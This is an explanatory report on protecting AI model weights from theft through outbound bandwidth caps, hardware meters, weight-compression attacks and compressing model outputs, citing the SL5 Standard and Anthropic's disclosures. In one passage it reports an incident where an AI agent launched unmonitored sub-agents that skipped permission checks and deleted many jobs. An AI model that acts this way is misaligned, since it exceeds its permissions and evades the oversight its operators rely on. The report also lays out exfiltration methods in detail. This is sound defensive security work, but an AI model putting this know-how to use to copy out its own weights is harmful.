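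An intruder can also use the spare capacity that a cap leaves for busy hours, without replacing any real answers. If the cap allows 1 terabyte a day and customers use 700 gigabytes, the intruder could use the remaining 300 gigabytes to send extra completions to accomplices' accounts. Customers would see no change, so the developer would have to spot the extra traffic in its own records.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

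Ordinary compression has to leave an AI model fast enough to run, but a thief can accept a copy that is useless at first and spend weeks repairing it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows. Their main claim is that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 "with minimal trade-offs".

The researchers compressed two versions of Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. After some training to repair the damage from compression, they tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 percent.

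| Model | Bits left per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The 16-fold claim comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is strictly a 14-fold reduction. That model lost only 1.6 points on the exam, but the typical probability it gave to the correct next token in ordinary web text fell by about a third. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points, though it was compressed less. Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, against a billion for the smaller model, so we can't tell from the results how much of the loss a thief could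 undo with more training. A billion tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the tokens used in Qwen2's original training, and a state could train on far more.

The upper end of the range has weaker support. Brown and colleagues compressed the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, while the restored weights stayed close to the originals. They did not test whether the restored model could still answer questions. They take the compression result as a sign that larger models are easier to compress, which would increase the risk to frontier developers.

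Defenders can therefore reasonably plan for a k of 16, though nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, also reported this figure. A k of 100 is speculative. An exam with one choice per question may also miss damage that would build up over a long agent task, so the practical loss could be larger than the scores indicate.

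An attacker might get a higher k by training a small imitation of the model inside the data center and stealing that instead. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many processors for a long time.

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences. One, extra training to make a model's weights harder to compress, increased the compressed size by 3 to 10 percent, so a theft that would have taken ten days would take at most eleven.

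Another defence, which Greenblatt had also suggested, was to keep rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could convert a layer's rearranged weights to a standard form and make the layer usable again with only tens of training steps. Restoring a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence may still make the attacker's work harder.

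They were most positive about a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Computing it for one layer took 0.1 seconds, and they could still read all of it after further training. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. A watermark doesn't lengthen T, but it could help investigators trace a stolen copy to a particular server and warn the developer of the theft.

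### A worked example

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and an attacker can compress them by a factor of 16, the attacker has to send out 2,000 / 16 = 125 gigabytes. If the service sends out 1 terabyte a day and the attacker can use all of it, the theft takes 125 / 1,000 of a day, or three hours.

Each row below changes only what it names and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change to the example | Data to send | L per day | T |
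|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 GB | 1 TB | 3 hours |
| Weights of 6 TB | 375 GB | 1 TB | 9 hours |
| No compression (k = 1) | 2 TB | 1 TB | 2 days |
| k = 4, for instance because the file is already rounded | 500 GB | 1 TB | 12 hours |
| k = 100 | 20 GB | 1 TB | 29 minutes |
| Ten times as much traffic | 125 GB | 10 TB | 18 minutes |
| Natural-looking text (a tenth of the data) | 125 GB | 100 GB | 30 hours |
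| Natural-looking text in one completion out of ten | 125 GB | 10 GB | 12.5 days |
| Output verification that leaves 0.5 percent usable | 125 GB | 5 GB | 25 days |
| One hidden bit per sentence | 125 GB | 1 GB | 125 days |

Plausible values of L differ by a factor of thousands, while S and k are each uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. The developer also has more control over L than over S or k. It cannot easily make a model larger just to protect it, and the compression experiments suggest that k will be hard to keep low.

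A limit that looks strict can still fail if the attacker compresses the weights. RAND's example for SL4 limited annual output to 5 percent of the weights' size. At that rate, sending the weights would take 20 years uncompressed, 15 months at k = 16, and about ten weeks at k = 100. The 0.5 percent in the table comes from Rinberg and colleagues, who calculate that verification would extend the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. They assume no compression (k = 1), and at k = 16 the 200 days would fall to 12.5.

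Brown and colleagues also considered a less powerful attacker, who hides data only in answers to fake or hijacked accounts. The model has 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The attacker uses 200,000 accounts, 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and a tenth of the data in each answer. With a k of 32, which they call extreme, these assumptions give the following times.

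| What each account receives per day | T without compression | T at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Images and speech make more difference here than compression does, which strengthens the case for creating them at the outer site.

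### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

A longer T helps only if the developer can use the time or if the weights lose value in the meantime. Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into three regimes. In a fast theft, the weights are stolen before people can intervene. Their example is an intruder on 10,000 servers, each of which leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, long enough for a security team to notice it and perhaps stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may no longer be worth much by the time the last piece arrives.

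The theft in the example takes only three hours. Customers would complain within minutes, but someone would then have to recognise that an apparent technical fault was a theft and decide to shut down the whole service. The developer could have the system cut the link automatically when too many answers look wrong, but ordinary faults might then cause outages.

For an intermediate theft, the quality of the monitoring matters as much as how long the theft takes. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability p of discovery per day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. They set p at 0.1 percent. In their text-only case, compression cuts T from 6,000 days to 188, which raises the attacker's chance of success from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent. If the developer's monitoring were ten times better, with p at 1 percent, the chance for the compressed weights would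 be only 15 percent. A fixed p is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because an attacker who sends more data per day is probably easier to notice.

The value of a slow theft depends on how quickly models go out of date. In July 2026, Pichai said that Google was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro and had already started the main training run for Gemini 4. A thief who needed two years to steal Gemini 3.5 Pro would get a model that Google had long since replaced, and might have been able to train or download a better one by then. Retiring a model can also stop the theft, because the thief can't fetch the missing pieces once the developer removes the model from its servers. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

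But an old stolen model can still do harm. A model that can break into a company's network today will still be able to break into networks that nobody has updated, even after its developer has released a stronger model. A thief may also want the weights to study the developer's methods or to find prompts that defeat the safeguards of its later models. The time limit therefore matters more to a thief who wants to compete commercially than to one who wants a weapon.

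To make the theft in the worked example take a year, the developer would have to hold L to about 340 megabytes a day, or 0.034 percent of the terabyte the service sends out. If the attacker could compress the weights by a factor of 100, the limit would be 55 megabytes a day.

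## Limiting the outbound rate in hardware

An outbound cap limits how fast any data can leave the isolated domain, so it slows theft even if nobody recognises the stolen bytes. In the worked example, a cap of 340 megabytes a day would make the theft take a year, but it would allow only 170,000 answers of 2 kilobytes a day, and the service sends 500 million. The developer therefore needs a device that can enforce a cap even against someone who controls the server, and a limit that still lets the service operate.

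### Why the limit has to be outside the server

A short program on the inference server that counts the bytes sent and blocks traffic past a quota is the easiest cap to build, but an intruder who controls the server can reset the counter or delete the program. A quota in the server's network card is little better, because the server usually configures the card. A network switch is a separate machine, but an intruder who steals an administrator's password may be able to change its settings too.

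A physically slow link limits the outbound rate regardless of software settings. An Ethernet port built for 100 Mbit/s, for example, can send at most 1.08 terabytes a day. Many newer ports support several speeds that software can select, so the developer has to find one without the faster modes. On an optical link, the equipment at the ends has to set the limit, because the fiber can carry far more data than any service needs. The slow part is safer at the outer end, because if a bribed technician installed a faster transmitter at the inner site, a slow receiver outside could not read its signal.

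The other option is a meter, a separate device that counts the bytes on the link and cuts the connection when they reach the limit. It can enforce rules that a slow link cannot, such as a daily total. To work against a compromised server, the meter must take no commands from the inner site, and all outbound traffic must pass through it. But a meter is a small computer that somebody could tamper with, so it makes sense to put it on a slow link, which still limits the loss if the meter fails.

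An uncapped 9 Gbit/s guard could pass the 125 gigabytes of compressed weights in the example in under two minutes, while a 100 Mbit/s link would need at least 2.8 hours.

### Greenblatt's single exit

Metering one cable does little if data can leave the building on another, unmetered cable. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research therefore starts with the building, which would have a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables, thick concrete everywhere else, and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Guards would search and scan everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff would work in groups of five who watch each other. People could come and go freely during construction, and the restrictions would begin once the model was in training.

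Inside the entrance, a physical splitter would divide the light in each outbound fibre and send copies to several meters. Greenblatt wanted the meters to be entirely different from one another, with some made by unusual manufacturing processes in case an attacker had planted a backdoor in ordinary chips. Metering is simple enough that a developer could build many of the meters from scratch. They would not need an internet connection, because each could show its count on an attached display for staff to read.

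A meter on a split fibre receives only a copy of the light, so it can raise an alarm but cannot stop the traffic without a cut-off switch on the main fibre. The developer has to decide how many meters must raise an alarm to trip the switch. If any one of three can trip it, an attacker has to corrupt all three, but every false alarm interrupts the service, causing six outages a year if each meter gives two false alarms. Requiring two meters to agree would prevent most of these outages, but an attacker would then have to corrupt only two meters.

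As a last defence, Greenblatt would use outbound cables that physically cannot carry data at high rates, so that sending all the weights would take a long time even if every meter failed.

The weak point is information that a byte counter misses, such as the timing of messages. Greenblatt thought the developer could keep this leak negligible, but perhaps only if the computers operating the cable were free of intruders. Keeping intruders out of those computers is much harder than ensuring that at least one of several meters has not been tampered with.

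### The control in the SL5 Standard

Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from March 2026, requires a physical limit on the bandwidth of data leaving the Weight Enclaves. The limit is meant to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". The standard adds this requirement to NIST control SC-7(10), which requires organisations to prevent data theft and to test their defences at intervals they choose.

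The requirement rests on the stated assumption that the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where this is false, the standard calls for other controls. The assumption can easily hold at this boundary, which lies between a Weight Enclave and the rest of the lab's internal network. If 1,000 researchers each received 1 megabyte of text a day, more than anyone could read, the total would be 1 gigabyte a day. An intruder who used all of that capacity would need 125 days to steal the compressed weights in the example, or more than three years if only a tenth of the capacity were usable.

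The assumption is far from true for the public service in the example, because two days of its answers take up as much space as the uncompressed weights.

The standard also suggests ways to reduce the bandwidth needed. A developer can put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave, remove the model's hidden reasoning from its answers, or send out combined results instead of raw ones. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the work to weaker models outside. Most of these methods suit research better than a chat service, whose customers pay for the text itself.

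The requirement doesn't specify a bandwidth limit. Developers should set one based on the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that theft is infeasible within "acceptable time scales". *Open Questions*, a page of the standard's web edition, lists the specific bandwidth thresholds as unresolved.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security controls. These bandwidth controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. They are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter set of protections under which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic called the bandwidth controls preliminary and experimental, while many of its other measures followed established practice at security-conscious organisations.

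In 2025 the controls seem to have relied largely on detection. According to Anthropic's announcement, its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even an intruder who had compromised a large part of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. It also saw the controls as preparation for an air gap, which it thought might eventually be necessary. Setting limits had already forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

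Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the limits as "network-level restrictions" that make stealing the weights slower and easier to detect. The next risk report, six months later, still listed them among ten security controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the outbound limits have a known weakness.

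Neither the 2025 document nor the February report gives a rate or states whether hardware enforces the limits. "Network-level" could describe a setting in a cloud provider's software. It is also unclear where the limits apply, because customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic required such partners to have equivalent security controls, but its examples did not include outbound limits.

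Anthropic does not present the controls as a defence against a determined state. Its ASL-3 protections do not cover such attackers, and in August it stated that no frontier developer, including itself, could currently stop them.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that illustrates the risk of relying on detection, although it involved the monitoring of AI agents rather than network traffic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and were not monitored. Staff found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A thief copying weights would leave no such obvious damage, but a hardware cap would slow the copying even if nobody detected it.

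Other leading labs know about the idea. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* thanks OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions, though this doesn't show that either company uses such a cap.

### Choosing the limit

A cap has to be high enough for the service's peak traffic. If the peak is again three times the average, the service in the example needs a link of 278 Mbit/s. That link could carry 3 terabytes a day, of which customers use only 1 terabyte.

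An intruder who leaves every real answer alone and fills the other two terabytes with extra completions can send the compressed weights in 90 minutes, or in 15 hours if the extra completions have to look like natural text. In the worked example, where the intruder replaced every real answer, sending the weights took three hours.

Standard parts can make the problem worse because common Ethernet speeds rise in steps from 10 to 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s. A single link for this service would have to run at 1,000 Mbit/s and could carry 10.8 terabytes a day. Three 100 Mbit/s links in parallel would match the service's needs much more closely.

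Planning for growth leaves more of the link's capacity unused. Traffic on Google's model APIs doubled in two quarters of 2026. A developer that expects the same growth and replaces its link once a year has to install four times the capacity it initially needs. The link could then carry 12 terabytes a day while customers used one, and an intruder could send the compressed weights through the unused capacity in about 16 minutes.

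The intruder still needs someone to receive the extra completions, because the guard passes only replies to open requests. At 5 bytes per token, 125 gigabytes is 25 billion tokens. If the developer charged $10 per million tokens, accomplices would pay $250,000, or $2.5 million if the text had to look natural. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, so the price would not deter them, though many heavy new users arriving at once might attract attention. An intruder who also controls the outer site can invent the requests and pay nothing.

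A meter can limit outbound data more tightly than a slow link because it can keep a running total. One common design adds credit at a steady rate r, up to a maximum balance B, and deducts credit for every byte sent. At most B + r × t can therefore leave in t days. B is the burst allowance, which lets traffic exceed r for a while.

Short bursts need little credit. Ten minutes at twice the average rate uses about 7 gigabytes more than usual, equal to 6 percent of the size of the compressed weights. Daily peaks need much more. Suppose traffic runs at three times the average for six hours and at a third of the average for the other eighteen, and the meter adds 1.1 terabytes of credit a day. The busy hours use 750 gigabytes, but the meter adds only 275 gigabytes in that time, so the account must hold 475 gigabytes when they begin.

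A full account would hold almost four times the credit the intruder needs. They could wait until it was full and then send the compressed weights in little more than an hour. Customers would notice nothing until the credit ran out, more than four hours into the busy period. The burst allowance therefore has to be much smaller than the compressed weights for the cap to protect them.

An hourly schedule avoids the large balance. The meter has a clock and a forecast of normal traffic, and allows slightly more than the forecast each hour. A 10 percent margin leaves about 100 gigabytes of spare capacity a day. The disadvantage is that a product launch or major news event can bring in more users than forecast.

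The table shows how long an intruder would need if they used only the spare capacity and left real answers alone.

| Cap | Spare capacity per day | T if all of it is usable | T for natural-looking text (a tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the average load | 2 TB | 90 minutes | 15 hours |
| 1.5 times the average, after moving background jobs to the night | 500 GB | 6 hours | 2.5 days |
| Hourly schedule with a 10 percent margin | 100 GB | 30 hours | 12.5 days |
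| Hourly schedule with a 1 percent margin | 10 GB | 12.5 days | 125 days |

An intruder can hide stolen data in real answers, and the cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Suppose a tenth of all outbound traffic can carry stolen data. With a cap at three times the average load, the intruder can take out 300 gigabytes a day and needs 10 hours to steal the weights. With a perfect cap that leaves no spare capacity, they can still take out 100 gigabytes a day and need 30 hours. Calibrating the cap precisely therefore makes the theft at most three times slower.

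A tight cap forces an intruder to tamper with answers that real customers read, which gives the developer a better chance of catching the intruder. To gain more from a cap, the developer has to reduce how much data the service needs to send.

### Other traffic through the same exit

Besides answers, the inner site sends out data that administrators need to control the machines, logs for security staff, and confirmations of software updates. Redwood Research published Greenblatt's guess that this additional traffic could be tiny in total. Greenblatt's example was SSH, the standard tool for operating a computer remotely.

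A low outbound limit could plausibly work for people typing commands. If ten administrators each receive 10 megabytes of screen text a day, the total is 100 megabytes, which fits on a line running at 9,600 bits per second. SSH encrypts its traffic, so a guard cannot read it, and SSH can also copy files. Giving SSH a separate line of that speed would solve much of the problem, because sending the compressed weights over it would take more than three years.

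Logs are much larger. One kilobyte for each of 500 million requests comes to 500 gigabytes a day, half as much as the answers. It is better to store and analyse the logs inside the isolated domain and send out only alerts and daily totals. Crash reports need particular care because they often contain a copy of the machine's memory, which on an inference server holds weights.

The lab's own researchers may also use the model heavily, so Greenblatt proposed an intermediate data center for them next to the inner one. Much of their data would never have to leave the local network, and the intermediate site would have its own limit on uploads to the outside world.

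Updates mostly travel into the serving network, but a new model has to leave the site where the developer trained it. Greenblatt would have people carry the weights by hand from the training site to the serving site. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* similarly requires encrypted physical media for any transfer out of a Weight Enclave that exceeds the bandwidth limit. Using physical media keeps the link slow but creates a second way out for the weights, since a few disks can hold a whole model and a meter on the cable won't measure what they carry. RAND's monthly limit for an isolated network would also include data carried out on disks.

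### When traffic reaches the cap

Too much traffic on a slow link only delays the answers. With a meter that enforces a daily limit, if a surge of users exhausts the allowance by 6 p.m., the service is down until midnight.

The developer would want to reduce outbound traffic before it reaches the hardware cap. The outer site could refuse requests from free accounts, ask for shorter answers, or send easy questions to a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. Ordinary software can handle this, because the cap still holds if an intruder takes over that software.

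Traffic near the cap is also a warning. The outer site can count the bytes it delivers to customers, and staff can compare that number with the meter's count. If the meter has counted far more, something other than answers is leaving the inner site. The comparison fails if the intruder also controls the outer site and falsifies its count, or if the intruder disguises the extra data as normal answers to accomplices. In the second case, the developer would have to look for odd patterns among its customers.

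A hard cap also gives attackers a way to disrupt the service. At the busiest time, the example service has no spare capacity, so 10 percent more traffic creates a growing queue. An attacker could generate that extra traffic, about 28 Mbit/s or 700,000 tokens per second, by requesting long answers in 14,000 conversations at once. At $10 per million tokens, this costs about $25,000 an hour. Limits on each account would make the attack harder, since the attacker would need more accounts. An intruder on the inference server could create the same queue for free by sending junk data.

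A backup link protects against broken equipment but not against this kind of attack, and it can weaken the cap. If two links can each run at the full limit, an intruder who uses both can send data out at twice the intended rate. The two links therefore have to share one limit. The SL5 Standard lists a similar problem under *Open Questions*, which is how to provide backups for encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail.

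The more serious danger is that the developer raises the cap in response to repeated outages. An attacker could create surges of fake traffic for a few weeks, wait for the developer to install a faster link, and then use the spare capacity to steal the weights. The developer can make this harder by basing the cap on traffic from long-standing customers and by requiring several people to approve any increase. If raising the cap also requires replacing a physical part at the site, nobody can do it remotely during an outage.

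## Making completions smaller before they leave

To lower the cap without turning customers away, the developer has to send less data per answer. Fitting the worked example's daily terabyte of text under the one-year cap of 340 megabytes would take a compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) of about 0.0003. Ordinary compression software falls far short of this. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of about 0.33 on most text for gzip, a common compression program. Rinberg also led the study behind the one-day estimate. The newer paper tests how much further language models can shrink each other's answers.

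### Leaving data inside

Some of what a model generates never has to leave the isolated network. Besides hidden reasoning, Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research mentions rejected samples. A developer can have the model write ten answers to the same prompt, use a grading program to pick the best and send only that one. If each answer is 400 tokens long, the model generates 4,000 tokens and only 400 leave.

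Agents produce many other intermediate outputs, such as drafts, notes and messages between copies of the model. These can stay inside too, unless a tool or a person outside needs them. When an agent changes ten lines of a 2,000-line file that the customer uploaded, the inner site can send just those lines, perhaps 400 bytes instead of 80 kilobytes, and the outer site can insert them into its copy.

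Greenblatt expected this to add a lot of complexity. A later request may refer to an earlier draft, so the inner site has to store the drafts and give them IDs. Greenblatt also wanted the developer to keep all outputs for later inspection and have another AI monitor them.

This stops outbound traffic from growing as models reason for longer. It doesn't shrink the terabyte in the example, which counts only the text that customers receive.

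### How arithmetic coding works

Greenblatt proposed shrinking the answers by keeping a copy of a weak model at each site. This could be any model whose theft the developer could accept, such as an open model or an older one like GPT-4 in a service that protects GPT-5. Both copies read the same prompt and the same answer so far, so they assign the same probabilities to the next token. The inner site then sends only enough information for the outer site to work out which token the strong model chose.

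Arithmetic coding does this with very few bits. *Waiting to Decompress* (Kipf, Schmidt et al., 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "the quick brown". The weak model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "fox", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.05 to "cat", which leaves 0.15 for everything else. The sender divides the numbers from 0 to 1 in the same proportions, so "fox" gets the range from 0 to 0.7, "dog" gets 0.7 to 0.8, and so on.

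If the strong model wrote "fox", the sender keeps the range from 0 to 0.7 and divides it again for the next token. If the weak model then gives "jumps" a probability of 0.8 and "over" 0.9, and each gets the first part of the remaining range, the range shrinks to 0–0.56 and then to 0–0.504. Every binary fraction that begins with a 0 lies between 0 and 0.5, so the single bit 0 is enough to identify all three words. As plain text they take 15 bytes, or 120 bits. If the strong model had written "dog" instead, with the same probabilities afterwards, the range would be 0.7–0.772 and the sender would need five bits, 10111.

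The outer site reverses the process by running its own copy of the weak model. The number falls in the range for "fox", so the site adds that word to the text and repeats the step for the next one.

A token to which the weak model gives probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits to encode. The average number of bits per token also depends on how often the strong model chooses each token, which is p in this table.

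| Next token | q (weak model) | Cost in bits | p (strong model) | p × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| dog | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| cat | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The last column adds up to 0.85 bits, which is the cross-entropy. Even a perfect imitation of the strong model would need 0.57 of those bits, because the strong model picks its tokens partly at random. The other 0.28 bits come from the weak model's wrong probabilities. Greenblatt would reduce that part by training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and by training the strong one to give short answers that the weak one can easily predict.

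The seed that the outer site sends with each prompt could reduce the random part. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) examines how often two parties pick the same item if they share random numbers but cannot communicate. If both models consider the same ten words equally likely, independent picks agree one time in ten, while picks based on the same random numbers can agree every time. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) shows that when the probabilities differ, the two still agree with a probability of at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. In the "fox" example d is 0.2, so the weak model would guess the right token at least two times in three, and the inner site would only have to correct the rest.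 Greenblatt was not certain which exact scheme would work best for randomly sampled answers.

### The first experiment

Fabien Roger ran a small test for Greenblatt's post with Pythia, a family of open models. Roger trained a larger model on answers from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, then trained a smaller one on the larger model's answers. The larger model always chose its most likely token, so there was no randomness to encode. On new answers, the smaller model's cross-entropy was below 1 bit per token.

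Compression improved as both models grew, as long as the gap in size between them stayed the same. Still, reaching 0.1 bits per token, the value in Greenblatt's GPT-6 estimate, seemed unlikely without further measures. The most promising measure was to train the large model to be predictable, which Roger did not test. Plain text takes about 40 bits per token, so even 1 bit per token would be a compression ratio of 0.025, but the models tested were weak and were answering simple instructions.

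### Adapters on real conversations

Rinberg and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between users and chatbots. Their weak model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is an open model with 7 billion weights and had not learned from the chatbots it had to predict. They sorted the conversations into 50 topics and trained an adapter for each of ten topics. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one kind of text.

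On conversations held out of training, the compression ratio was 0.18 for Mistral without an adapter and 0.09, or 1.37 bits per token, with the adapter for the right topic. Code improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10, and role-play compressed best, at 0.05.

Both sites have to use the same adapter, but they don't need to send the choice across the boundary because each can make it from the prompt, which both have. A simple program that read only the prompt found the right topic 55 percent of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10 because even a wrong adapter lowered it to 0.13 on average. On a second collection of chats, the ratio was 0.17 without adapters and 0.10 with them. On Wikipedia articles, the adapters only cut the ratio from 0.176 to 0.148, perhaps because chatbots write in a more uniform style than encyclopedia editors.

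These ratios are relative to tokens stored as plain numbers of about 15 bits each. Relative to ordinary text at 40 bits per token, 1.37 bits would be a ratio of 0.034. Rinberg and colleagues report a ratio near 0.09 for both baselines, so this section uses 0.09, though it may understate the saving.

At a compression ratio of 0.09, the service in the example sends 90 gigabytes a day instead of a terabyte. If the developer lowers the cap to match, an intruder who uses all of it needs 33 hours to send the compressed weights instead of three. The cap has to leave room for answers that compress badly. A list of random passwords may need close to 15 bits per token, so an attacker who requests such answers could fill the link with about a tenth as many requests as before.

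### Running the weak model at both ends

The method needs a language model to process every token twice more, once at each site. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) tried to speed this up. Their best result was 181 kilobytes of text per second on one Nvidia A100 processor, using a model with only half a billion weights and achieving a compression ratio of 0.14. They consider the method impractical for work that needs quick responses or high throughput, because ordinary compression programs are thousands of times faster. Kipf and colleagues calculate that the method would take 120 years to pay for itself through cheaper storage, compared with ordinary compression.

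The cost is easier to justify for a developer protecting its weights, because it would be paying for security rather than storage. A terabyte a day is 11.6 megabytes per second, so 64 such processors per site could handle the average load, and about 190 could handle the peak. If speed falls in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-weight model would need about 2,700 processors per site. A service with 500 million answers a day could probably afford that.

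The added delay should be small for streamed chat. The outer site has to decode one token at a time, because each prediction depends on the token before it. If the weak model takes 5 milliseconds per token, a ten-token chunk arrives 50 milliseconds later.

Headers take up a larger share of small messages, though. In Greenblatt's batches of ten tokens for each of 128 users, the content shrinks to about 220 bytes at 1.37 bits per token. The usual 40 bytes of internet headers would add 18 percent, while a 16-bit batch ID adds less than 1 percent.

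The two copies of the weak model must also calculate exactly the same probabilities, which is a harder problem. Processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle at once. If a tiny difference makes the outer site pick the wrong token, its next prediction starts from the wrong text, and the rest of the answer becomes nonsense. Kipf and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of texts processed together, which is harder when users come and go.

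Rinberg and colleagues suggest restarting the code about every 64 tokens, so that an error spoils only one block. This adds about 0.125 bits per token, or 9 percent. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) proposes another method, PMATIC, which rounds the probabilities so that both sites usually get the same values, and sends extra "helper bits" where they might not. When Rinberg and colleagues tried PMATIC on question-and-answer transcripts, it needed 0.75 bits per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.45. In the tests by Adams and colleagues, PMATIC ran out of time. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) reports that PMATIC tolerates only small differences, and proposes a more flexible alternative. Reliable decoding across different machines is still an open problem.

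### Shorter answers

Arithmetic coding gives the customer exactly the text the strong model wrote. If the wording may change, the developer can shrink completions further by having the model write less. Rinberg and colleagues tested this with Opus, the largest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, on 90 competition problems from the American mathematics exam AIME and 257 short programming tasks. Mistral again compressed the text.

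On the AIME problems, one ordinary answer had a ratio of 0.073. Generating ten answers and sending the most compressible one lowered the ratio to 0.063. Asking Opus to rewrite its answer "as succinctly as possible" helped much more, lowering it to 0.039, or 0.034 with the best of ten rewrites.

Rewriting removes phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which took few bits to send because the weak model predicts them well. The remaining text is harder to predict, so it compresses less. In one typical case with Haiku, the smallest Claude 4.5 model, rewriting shortened a solution from 2,100 characters to 590 and raised the ratio of compressed to uncompressed size from 5.3 to 9.5 percent. The compressed size still fell by about half.

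This method makes the user wait because the model has to finish the long draft before it can shorten it. A 400-token draft takes about 8 seconds. A model that reasons before answering could write the draft in its hidden reasoning and avoid the extra step.

Shortening a completion also changes what the customer receives. A language model may be able to recover the solution from a terse rewrite that a student cannot follow, and Rinberg and colleagues did not test the rewrites on people. The weak model at the outer site could expand the text again, but it might add mistakes. Users may not know they are reading a rewrite, which Rinberg and colleagues consider most worrying in high-stakes fields. Customers who order a translation or a contract need the full text.

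### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method in the paper sends no text at all. It works like the game Twenty Questions:

1. Haiku, at the outer site, tries to solve the user's problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, for example whether a certain step is correct.
3. Opus, at the inner site, answers them.
4. Haiku reads the ten answers and revises its solution for the user.

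The inner site can generate the same questions by running its own copy of Haiku, so only the ten one-bit answers have to cross the boundary. Together they are between 0.0006 and 0.0037 times the size of a full answer from Opus. If the two copies of Haiku produce different questions, the outer site can send its questions in through a data diode.

Rinberg and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of problems Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right that were correct after the revision. It was 23 to 72 percent on five easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on three harder ones.

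But this process also gives Haiku extra time to think, which might help even without Opus. A control experiment measured this effect by having Haiku answer its own questions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Recovered, Opus answering | Recovered, Haiku answering itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
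| MATH, number theory | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |

Haiku does almost as well when it questions itself, which the outer site can have it do without using the link. Opus's answers add about 2 percentage points on average, and on three of the eight benchmarks they make no difference or lower the score. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't come from compressing information from Opus. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems.

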